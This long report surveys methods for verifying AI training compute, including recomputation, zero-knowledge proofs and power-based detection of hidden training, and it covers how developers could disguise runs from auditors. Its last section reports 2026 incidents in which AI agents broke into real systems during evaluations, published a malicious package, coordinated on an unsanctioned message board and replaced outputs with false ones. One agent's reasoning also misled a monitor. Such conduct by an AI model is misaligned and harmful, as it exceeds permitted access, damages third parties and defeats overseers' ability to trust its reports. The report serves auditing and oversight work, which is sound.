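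They say their tests caught every published attack on an earlier method of this type, but they do not claim proof that the tests will withstand new ones. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the EU threshold. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored outputs, because nobody knows the data in advance. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a large part of frontier training.

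Even a perfect version could miss runs. The developer chooses one of the numbers in the seed so that it can repeat an experiment with different random starts. It could train ten versions of a model, keep the best, and hand over an honest transcript for that one. The transcript would pass every test, and the verifier would learn nothing about the other nine.

### Small numerical differences between chips

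Recomputation is complicated because different chips can give different results. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, the format cannot represent −65,503, so the result rounds to −65,504, and adding 65,504 gives 0.

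Different GPU models combine numbers in different ways, so one short multiplication came to 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Over a long training run, such differences can build up until an honest re-run ends with noticeably different weights. A verifier who allows for this may also accept some false results.

One solution is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (2025) describes software that does this and produces identical results on different hardware. But with it, training a Llama model with about a billion weights took around 60% longer on an A100, a slowdown few developers would accept on a large run.

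Badash and colleagues leave the developer's calculation unchanged and reproduce the GPU's rounding afterwards. They ran tests to work out how Nvidia's matrix-multiplication circuits add and round, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPU's exactly in every test, across three generations of GPU and three number formats, including matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The auditor only has to know which GPU the developer used.

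Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but replaying a run exactly also requires keeping the same order in every other operation and when combining results across chips. An ordinary processor is far slower than a GPU at this work, so the method suits spot checks better than repeating long segments.

Other researchers accept the differences and try to set limits on them. *TAO* (2025) gives each type of operation its own tolerance, which is stricter than applying one loose tolerance to the final result. *DiFR* (2025) uses statistical tests to check inference. It notes that suitable software can remove much of the variation on fixed hardware, but predicts that statistical checks will still be needed where companies use a mix of chips and programs.

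Badash and colleagues object that a dishonest provider could keep harmful changes small enough to stay within such limits. This is a valid concern about backdoors, but it matters less for finding missing runs, because a separate run would have completely different weights and would still need chip time.

### Receipts signed by hardware

If each chip had the receipt-signing processor that Petrie and colleagues sketched, an auditor could avoid much of this recomputation. The closest existing technology is confidential computing, which some processors and AI chips support. The chip runs a program in a protected area and issues a signed statement identifying the software it loaded.

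*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, describes the weaknesses of this approach. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the keys. The approach gives limited protection against someone who can physically attack the chip, and existing versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running models whose weights fill several terabytes. Shavit also expected that a determined owner with unlimited access could defeat a chip's security, so the 2023 scheme has inspectors look for physical damage.

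*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to use trusted hardware with older GPUs. The GPU does most of the computation, while a protected area on another processor keeps the official copy of the model. The protected program secretly selects some training steps, recomputes all or part of them, and stops training if the GPU's result differs by more than a set tolerance. The paper applies this to differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one item in its training data. The same kind of check could be useful in other training.

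Recomputing a step in the protected area is much slower than running it on the GPU, so the checks have to be rare. They can still catch repeated cheating. Suppose the program checks one step in 1,000 and a developer falsifies 5,000 steps in a long run. The chance that at least one check falls on a false step is about 99%. If the developer falsifies only one step, the chance is 0.1%.

Receipts like these are evidence about the work a chip did in its protected mode. If the owner can switch that mode off, the same chip can do other work without issuing a receipt.

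### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that a run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP while keeping the model's design secret. Until recently, this seemed far too expensive for training. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that it would multiply the cost of a run by about 500,000. Earlier systems also had to convert the calculation into a different kind of arithmetic, so they proved something slightly different from what the GPUs had done.

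*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a five-stage design that needs much less computation.

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that fix the model's design, its data and its starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the data, and the developer proves that it carried out one training step on them.
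3. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Separate devices on the network cables, ideally owned by the auditor, hash the traffic between machines.
4. Once the developer can no longer change this record, the auditor reveals which steps to check. The developer reruns those steps and proves that randomly selected results agree with the published hashes and, where relevant, the network traffic.
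5. Each proof updates a running total of operations, which must stay below a maximum that the developer declared at the start.

The saving comes mainly from sampling, because the developer has to prove only randomly chosen entries in the results, not every multiplication. If 1% of the steps in a run are false, checking 1,000 random steps would miss all the false ones only about four times in 100,000. But the same check would have only a 0.1% chance of detecting a single false step in a run of a million steps.

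Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would cost 2–10% of the budget for a model like Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Most of this would come from making the GPUs produce identical results each time, which would add 1.6–8.2%. The 1.6–8.2% range is based on tests of a model with seven billion weights on eight H100s, so it may not hold for thousands of GPUs. Hashing would add 0.5–1.5%, and storing the latest 100 versions of the weights, about 81 terabytes, would add almost nothing. Some common ways of dividing a model among chips would cost more until somebody writes new software.

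They think a deployable proof of concept is possible in about 36 months, around mid-2029, if there is coordinated progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change each weight. Nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs normally use. The paper's first target is a model with a million weights, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign of the whole protocol. The 36 months is therefore better seen as a research goal than as a delivery date.

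The design also covers only part of frontier training. It does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or "mixture-of-experts" models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each token.

Hardware faults would complicate exact checks even within the intended scope. Chips produce wrong results without triggering an error report, perhaps once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. An honest run of ten million GPU-hours could therefore contain 100 to 1,000 steps that fail an exact check, and a dishonest developer could blame faults for changes it made itself. Researchers still need to find a way to tell faults from deliberate changes.

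The method seems most promising against a developer that understates the compute in a declared run. If the model is larger than declared, its weights will not match the published hashes. Extra steps will produce extra network traffic, and undeclared data will fail the check against the published dataset. A developer that used ten times as much data as it declared would fail 90% of these data checks, so two checks would catch it 99% of the time. With only 10% extra data, about 9% of checks would fail, and the auditor would need 49 checks for the same confidence.

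A run that the developer never declared has no published hashes to check. The network devices might detect such a run if it used the monitored cluster and sent data between machines, but they cannot monitor traffic among the GPUs inside a single server. They could therefore miss an experiment on eight GPUs in one machine.

### What verified runs show about missing ones

All of these methods can show that a declared run happened as declared. Shavit notes that companies could not prove they had trained no other models by voluntarily publishing hashed transcripts of their large runs. To rule out other runs, the auditor still needs compute accounting, which checks that verified workloads and idle time add up to the full capacity of every chip the developer controls.

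To account for all its capacity, a developer must prove how long the work took as well as that it happened. Recomputation confirms the number of operations, but the developer may have completed them faster than it claims. Making results reproducible also slows training, and the developer can overstate by how much. In the earlier example, a developer with 100,000 GPUs declared 31.0 million GPU-hours of work in a fortnight. Suppose the auditor accepts that reproducible training slowed this work by 8.2%, when the developer had reduced the delay to 1.6%. The work would then have taken only 29.1 million GPU-hours, leaving 1.9 million for something else. That is three times the unexplained compute in the original example, even though every declared run would pass recomputation.

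The auditor could reduce this uncertainty by timing a sample of the declared work on the same type of chip, or by requiring signed start and end times. The auditor could also check the chip's memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to use memory challenges, or proofs that a chip has erased its memory, as a basis for showing what a data centre is doing. If a chip can answer questions quickly only when declared data fill its memory, quick, correct answers are evidence that it had no room for another model at that moment. This might work on existing hardware, which would be a major advantage over other schemes that need new chips.

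### How ready the tools are

None of these methods was ready to verify a complete frontier training run in 2026. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, many of the approaches discussed at the May meeting were not yet suitable for use at scale. Participants thought the methods could be used sooner for inference, especially to prove which version of a model is running. Customers and auditors want to know that outside evaluators tested that version, and developers want to detect tampering, so there is a commercial reason to build such tools.

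At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that recomputes a model's outputs despite small numerical differences. Anthropic had publicly committed to build a prototype that signs outputs so others can trace them to particular weights. The workshop report lists evidence about training, including the amount of compute used, as a direction for future research.

Zero-knowledge proofs started out very slow but are improving quickly. vimalakirti (2026), a speaker at the meeting, estimated that proving inference takes more than 1,000 times the resources of running the model, and reported a tenfold improvement over the best earlier method. That improvement was for GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Even if the full improvement applied to the 1,000-fold figure, proving an output would still take about 100 times the resources of producing it.

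Tools for verifying inference would help auditors check completeness for only part of the compute. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, capabilities R&D uses about three times as much compute as serving customers. An auditor who could verify every customer request would still have to find out how the R&D compute was used, which is where an unlisted training run is easiest to disguise.

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya reports that participants in a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a minimum viable product but were still finalising their papers on the technical architecture. New hardware will probably take longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips designed for verification to need six to ten years, including certification and installation.

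Developers could take some of Shavit's suggested steps without waiting for new chips. They could keep hashed transcripts of their large runs, help each other check them with simple tests, and let outside groups practise inspecting chips in their data centres. The transcripts would be worth starting early, because an auditor cannot recompute a segment after the developer has deleted its checkpoints.

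## Experiments that detect training from power and electric current

An auditor can re-run declared work to check whether it happened as described, but this doesn't show whether a chip listed as idle or as serving customers was really training a model. Electricity use could provide evidence of this, because every calculation takes energy and a developer cannot edit readings from a meter that somebody else owns. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well power or current readings distinguish training from other work. The readings worked well when nobody tried to hide the training, and usually when somebody did. But the measurements came from at most eight chips at a time, and the only test of a whole site was a simulation.

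### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results to update the model's weights together. The chips draw close to full power while they calculate and less while they wait for the exchange to finish. A step takes about a second, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second throughout the run.

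The swing is large because the chips' power use rises and falls at the same time. If 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts together, the site's total varies by a megawatt. If they varied at unrelated times, most of the variation would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by about 10 kilowatts.

Power use during inference can also fluctuate a lot, but not at one regular frequency, because requests arrive at irregular times and differ in length, and the serving software keeps adding requests to the batch and removing them. Training takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference, because the chips must compute how to change the weights as well as make a prediction.

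Estimates of the swing's size differ. In the model that Ko and Zhu (2025) used to study AI sites' effect on the power grid, in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, calculation fills 55–80% of each cycle and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth these swings, puts the drop at 80–95% for some large clusters. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike at the start of the exchange, before power falls. A detector that looks for regular repetition could use any of these patterns, though a deeper swing would be easier to find.

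### Where the sensor sits

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the counters built into each chip, the sensors closest to the calculation, to recognise training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe for much longer recordings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole site.

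| Study | Sensor | Who controls the readings | Data | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip | Whoever runs the machine | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one GPU's cables | Auditor | 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
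| Kimpson | Probe on one GPU's cables | Auditor | 23.4 hours of current | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the whole site | Auditor | Simulated power | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | At least 87% of day-long runs detected |

The percentages are not directly comparable because some are for a few seconds of data and others for a whole day, and each study used its own set of disguises.

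### Counters on the chip

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the model's weights or data. They recorded about 117 GPU-hours of training, inference and other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining, then fitted a classifier to label each stretch of readings as training or not. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook 3.06% of non-training work for training.

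In each of five rounds, they then devised new ways to disguise training, tested them on the classifier, and refitted it with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. To see how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they left each family in turn out of its examples and tested it on that family. It detected 15 of the 20 families at least 90% of the time.

In the last round, the person hiding the training could study the classifier's inner workings. An earlier version of the classifier missed up to 94% of this training. After the classifier was refitted with examples of similar attacks, its average detection rate was about 87% for one family of unseen attacks and 43% for the other. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught every case that used that disguise. This is only partly reassuring, because an auditor cannot know whether the examples include the disguise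 a developer will use.

Training on several GPUs was harder to hide because they have to exchange data. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine.

The larger problem is that a developer that controls the software delivering these readings could invent them, or replay readings recorded during legitimate work to conceal a hidden run. A better classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume protected hardware that reads the counters, signs the results and checks the monitoring program. A cloud provider monitoring its customers needs this less, because customers normally control their own programs but not the underlying machine. The method would help with Seferis and Fist's plan to detect training divided among providers, which requires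 each provider to recognise training on its own chips.

An outside meter can also detect some activity that the GPU's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 jobs on a desktop computer plugged into a smart plug. For ordinary work, each extra watt on the GPU's counter corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some disguises, however, made the computer's main processor work hard, which raised the power used by everything apart from the GPU to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 for ordinary AI and scientific work. The plug measured this increase, which the GPU's counters could not show.

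### A probe on the power cables

Gargiulo and Kulp measured electric current with a probe that senses the magnetic field around the cables, so they did not need to rely on the chip's software. They took about ten million readings a second from one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Using five seconds of readings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

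A single GPU doesn't have to wait for other chips, so the classifier relied on other signs. The clearest was a drop in current during weight updates, when the GPU mostly moves data in memory instead of calculating.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69% in the examples they measured. They tested a classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. They then added a rule that detects the brief dip when the weights change, which raised detection under the fourth disguise to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule for that disguise, its success is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has thought of yet.

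Classifiers may also transfer poorly to another developer's work. Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tested them on new recordings from an H200. One missed the hardest hidden run completely, and the other labelled all the time spent processing customers' prompts as training. Kimpson's equipment sampled the current differently, which may explain part of the failure. An auditor would still need to test a classifier on the site's own permitted work before relying on it.

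### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson also tested an approach, described earlier by Scher and Thiergart, that needs no examples of training. The auditor records the current while the chip does permitted work, then raises an alarm when later readings differ too much from this baseline. This suits a search for missing entries quite well, because the auditor does not have to guess what kind of job the developer left out.

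The chip ran a small language model with 168 million weights. Its declared activities were reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. On the main test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within periods of reply generation. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recording had not cut short, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Of these, 47 began while an alarm was already on.

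The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the recordings of declared inference lasted less than half an hour. It raised none during inference, but with so little data the true rate there could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many for an auditor watching every chip separately, because 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour.

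### When the baseline is wrong

The method depends on a baseline, which the auditor has to record on the developer's own chips. Kimpson used one set of recordings, of normal work, to train the monitor to score how unusual a reading is, and a second set to place the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of that set's readings exceed. Kimpson then changed the sets on purpose and found that a mistake in either one can ruin the monitor.

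| Change to the baseline | Alarms during declared work | Hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 bursts caught |
| Idle time missing from both sets | On for 99.97% of idle time | 164 of 188 bursts began with an alarm already on |
| Idle time missing from the examples but present in the threshold set | None | All 188 bursts missed |
| Training makes up about 5% of the threshold set | Fewer than before | Hardest hidden run missed completely |
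| Training makes up 7% of the examples | No increase seen | One common kind of training missed completely |

If the auditor forgets to record idle time, the monitor flags it and raises almost constant alarms. This is annoying but safe, because the auditor can see that something is wrong. If idle time is missing only from the examples, which can happen without anyone cheating, it still gets a high score, but the threshold rises to accommodate it. Training then falls below the threshold too. The monitor raises no alarms on declared work, as a good one would, but it misses everything the developer hides.

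A dishonest developer could also prevent alarms by secretly training while the auditor records the baseline. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training, or a minute and a half, to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected the hardest hidden run at all. Including training in the examples the monitor learns from has a similar effect because the monitor learns to treat it as normal, although the hardest run went completely undetected only when training made up 60% of the examples.

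The baseline is therefore another record whose completeness and accuracy an auditor has to check. Kimpson recommends that auditors witness the recording under conditions that prevent training. The recording should also cover several days, because in a separate small test, a baseline from one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the remaining work in that session.

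Auditors should then test the monitor by running known training on the chip. This would expose the mistake with idle time, because the monitor in that case flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But it might not reveal that the developer had slipped 18 windows into the threshold set, because the monitor in that case still flagged over 99% of ordinary training. So the test job has to resemble the declared work about as closely as a hidden job would.

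An alarm means only that the chip's work differed from the baseline. Kimpson's monitor also raised an alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI, so an auditor would have to investigate before accusing anybody of training. The monitor might not detect a safety evaluation missing from the records, because running a model on test questions is inference and may look much like answering customers.

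### A meter on the whole site

Putting a probe on every GPU would be a large undertaking. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter on a site's power supply could detect a large training run, even though the rhythm of the training steps drifts. A slow chip or a congested network link can lengthen every step for minutes or hours, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. The researchers instead adapted a tracking method from sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

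1. Take five minutes of power readings and cut them into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly power varies at 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Compare each strength with the typical strength in the same piece, so that a change in the site's overall activity does not look like a rhythm.
4. Choose one frequency in each piece to form a path through all 36. Add up the strengths along the path, and subtract a penalty for every jump in frequency.
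5. Find the path with the highest score and divide that score by the number of pieces. Report training if the result exceeds a threshold.

Every trace has a best path, even if that path only connects random fluctuations. Training scores higher because the same rhythm continues from one piece to the next. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.91, so that 1% of simulated traces without the large training run exceeded it. In one example, inference scored 0.73.

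When the simulated developer did not try to hide its training, the tracker detected at least 96% of it, even when the rhythm drifted strongly. The better of two simpler tests detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging, so electricity bills are too coarse for this method.

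These results are for large runs. In the simulation, the main job used 90% of the peak power for AI work, and the researchers compared sites where this job was training with sites where it was inference. In a further test, the tracker still found every run when the main job's share was as low as 20%. A job on 256 GPUs at a site with 100,000 would have a share of about 0.3%, far below any share they tested.

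### False alarms and a day of observation

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, a site without a large training run would produce about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. If the windows were independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm would be only about 6%. Shorter windows produce more false alarms at the same error rate. At the 3.06% error rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, checking one chip every 30 seconds would give about 88 false alarms a day.

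The auditor therefore needs a false-alarm rate for the whole period of observation. One option is to make each window much stricter. To keep the daily rate at 0.1%, each of the 288 windows would need a rate of about 3.5 in a million, and a faint rhythm would rarely pass such a test. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from many windows. They compared each score with 5,000 scores from simulated windows without the large run and calculated p, roughly the share that were at least as high. They then converted p into a factor:

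factor = 1 / (2√p)

The monitor multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 has a factor of about 0.7, which lowers the product. A window that beats all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, so two such windows are enough to raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, the monitor raised three false alarms, close to the intended rate of 0.1% a day.

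The simulated training filled the whole day. If a run began after a day of honest inference, the product would be so small that even perfect scores would take about an hour and a half to raise it above 1,000. Auditors could restart the calculation regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### The cost of hiding from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Some changed the timing of the steps, and others changed the work in each step or mixed training with other jobs. Seven of the eight hid a large share of training from the simpler tests. Of the four whose effect on chip speed the researchers measured, only varying the work in each step did so without slowing the chips. Only extreme versions of that disguise, which made the steps very irregular, hid more than a quarter of windows from the tracker, and the strongest hid 73%.

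The combined test caught 44% of these disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It missed 26 of the 200 runs. Longer observation would probably not catch many more, because the evidence against 25 of the 26 was not growing on average.

This disguise did not slow the chips, but it made the model learn less from the same amount of computation. In real training of a small model, the strongest form of the disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. Another version needed 267% more, and the test still caught every run that used it within six hours. A developer would prefer the first version, so 93% is the more useful estimate of the extra compute needed to hide training. Careful retuning reduced that extra compute to about 81%.

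The extra compute gives an auditor another chance to notice the run. A run that would normally take 12 million GPU-hours would take about 23 million with 93% more compute, and the developer would have to keep the additional 11 million out of the compute accounts too. The model in this experiment had only 30 million weights. The researchers do not know whether hiding a frontier model's training would increase compute by as large a percentage, or whether somebody could find a disguise that uses less.

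### Other loads and smoothed power

One weakness of the facility study is that its power data are simulated. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers had no readings from a real site to test it against. They built the model of inference from descriptions of how serving software works. If real inference has a steadier rhythm than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher than the study found.

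Some activity other than training also repeats regularly. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk evaluations, groups of chips that only read prompts, and the chips' own power controls. On one real GPU, these controls produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second, which is within the range the tracker searches. An auditor could list the harmless rhythms at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with noise from their instruments, but a developer who knew the list could exploit it.

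Operators may also smooth a site's power draw for innocent reasons, since large swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that draws extra power to fill the dips. On a real training cluster, it removed the visible pulses completely. A faint rhythm might survive, since the simulated tracker did find training whose dips the researchers had partly filled in. But until someone tests the tracker on a smoothed site, an auditor should not treat steady power as evidence that nobody is training.

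Batteries can have the same effect. Kimpson and colleagues suggest adding a second meter, either between the battery and the chips or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the rhythm of training. Moving the meter would probably not help against a smoothing program, because the chips themselves draw the extra power.

### Sites that train openly

The facility study assumes a site that has declared inference and is secretly training. Someone auditing a leading developer may more often face a site that trains openly all day. Capabilities R&D took 64% of the compute in Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, so a power meter at such a site would show training almost constantly. Detecting training would not reveal whether one run was missing from the developer's list.

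An auditor could try to match each rhythm with a declared run, but the rhythms may overlap. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) notes that sites increasingly run many nearly identical jobs at once, such as copies of the same run or large groups of fine-tuning jobs. It also considers whether jobs that share a power limit could synchronize. If they did, they would be even harder to count.

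The auditor could instead ask whether the site used more energy than its declared runs require. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work would still be possible if the energy reading were perfect. The answer depends mainly on how precisely the auditor knows the energy cost of each operation:

hidden work ≤ (declared work × range of its energy cost + range of overhead energy) / lowest energy cost of hidden work

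On an Nvidia A100, declared work with 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending on the data. Hidden work with 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.51. If the declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, the uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation leaves room for hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51, or about 90% of capacity. Uncertainty about overhead, the energy the chip uses apart from its calculations, adds another 26%, for a total of 116%. The total can exceed 100% because this chip can handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

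The 116% is an upper limit, and the researchers do not claim that a developer could reach it. In an experiment, they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while keeping the energy total within what honest work could explain. Some of the possible hidden work would also be useless to a developer, who would be unlikely to train a frontier model with 8-bit numbers. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, the limit would be 66%.

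Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the 116% limit to about 34%, but only if the auditor also knew the chip's clock speed. Auditors have no ready way to check this speed, and without it the limit stays near 100%. The researchers reached their lowest figure, 5.9%, by also assuming that hidden work uses at least as much energy as two language-model calculations they had measured, and that the chip's overhead is never as low as that of a cold, unused chip.

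They measured single chips and do not extend the formula to a whole site. If 5.9% applied to all 100,000 GPUs in the earlier example, the developer could hide about 2.0 million GPU-hours of full-speed work in a fortnight. That is more than three times the 0.6 million GPU-hours that the developer's records left unexplained.

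## Reviews of past runs after the 2026 security incidents

Most of the methods described so far are proposals or small experiments. Developers' records had a more practical test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke into other organisations' computers. The developers had to find out what had happened and whether it had happened before. A search through past runs for events that nobody noticed at the time is a look-back review.

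Look-back reviews pose a slightly different problem from compute accounting. The developers had already stored evidence of the runs, and the hard part was finding every run of a certain kind and working out what the agents did in it. Reviewers relied mainly on transcripts, which record what an agent read, wrote and did during one run, often including its written reasoning.

### Anthropic's first search

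On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began looking for similar events in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

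In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the incidents either.

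Finding six runs among 141,006 within about a day suggests that the transcripts were well kept and easy to search. But the selection of those runs was incomplete. In September, Anthropic explained that it had used AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

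The fourth incident was therefore outside the 141,006 runs. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August, about seven months after the event, while gathering records for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR had not yet begun investigating these incidents, so preparing the records was enough to reveal that the first selection was incomplete.

### How much a random re-check could find

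An auditor who doubted the first search could reread a random sample of the 141,006 runs. If the search had missed ten affected runs, the auditor would need to read about 36,500 runs, or 26% of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a sample of that size, each affected run has a 74% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. The earlier sampling formula, which allows repeated draws, gives a sample size of about 30% of the total.

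If the search had missed only one run, the auditor would need to read 95% of the transcripts. The transcripts are also long, since the affected runs lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even at one hour per transcript, reading 36,500 would take 20 people a year. The run from January was not among the 141,006, so no sample of them could have included it.

Testing the search itself would take less work. The auditor could alter some transcripts to include a break-in, add them to the collection without telling the people who run the search, and count how many the search finds. If it found all of 59 planted transcripts, the auditor could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar cases. Real incidents might look different from the planted ones, so the test would be weaker evidence about kinds of break-in that nobody had imagined.

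### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial filter for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

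This wider search was a much better test of completeness than the first because it started from traces of activity, while the first relied on Anthropic's mistaken beliefs about which tests could have reached the internet. But the wider search included only "many" of the non-cyber evaluations, so an auditor would still want a list of the transcripts it left out.

Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the search would catch unknown ones. A search that caught half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four beforehand and may have designed the search with them in mind.

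Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts adds another risk. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic later tested one of its existing monitors on this transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to judge them harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wider search evidently did not fail in this way here, but reviewers who use a model to search transcripts should probably run the search both with and without the reasoning.

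Human reviewers had a similar problem interpreting Claude's transcripts. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, largely because Claude had written that the targets were simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless. Anthropic admitted that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude wrote.

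A developer's search for past incidents may also miss tests run by outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The outside tester may hold the fullest transcript of such a run, so an auditor needs a list of everyone who tested the developer's models.

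### Three records of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face left better evidence than most incidents because several organisations held records of it. It began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on two sets of records from OpenAI, and Hugging Face worked from a third set.

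| Record | Contents | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agents' message board, from OpenAI | About 1.2 million entries, which make up over 70,000 messages and files | Messages that agents sent by other routes |
| Agent transcripts, from OpenAI | About 1,300 runs, with the agents' reasoning | Activity lost when the software reset, and real outputs that agents replaced with false ones |
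| Logs that Hugging Face recovered | About 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July | Actions that left no trace in those logs, and the agents' reasoning |

The numbers in the table are not comparable because one file on the board could take up hundreds of entries and an agent could take many actions without sending a message.

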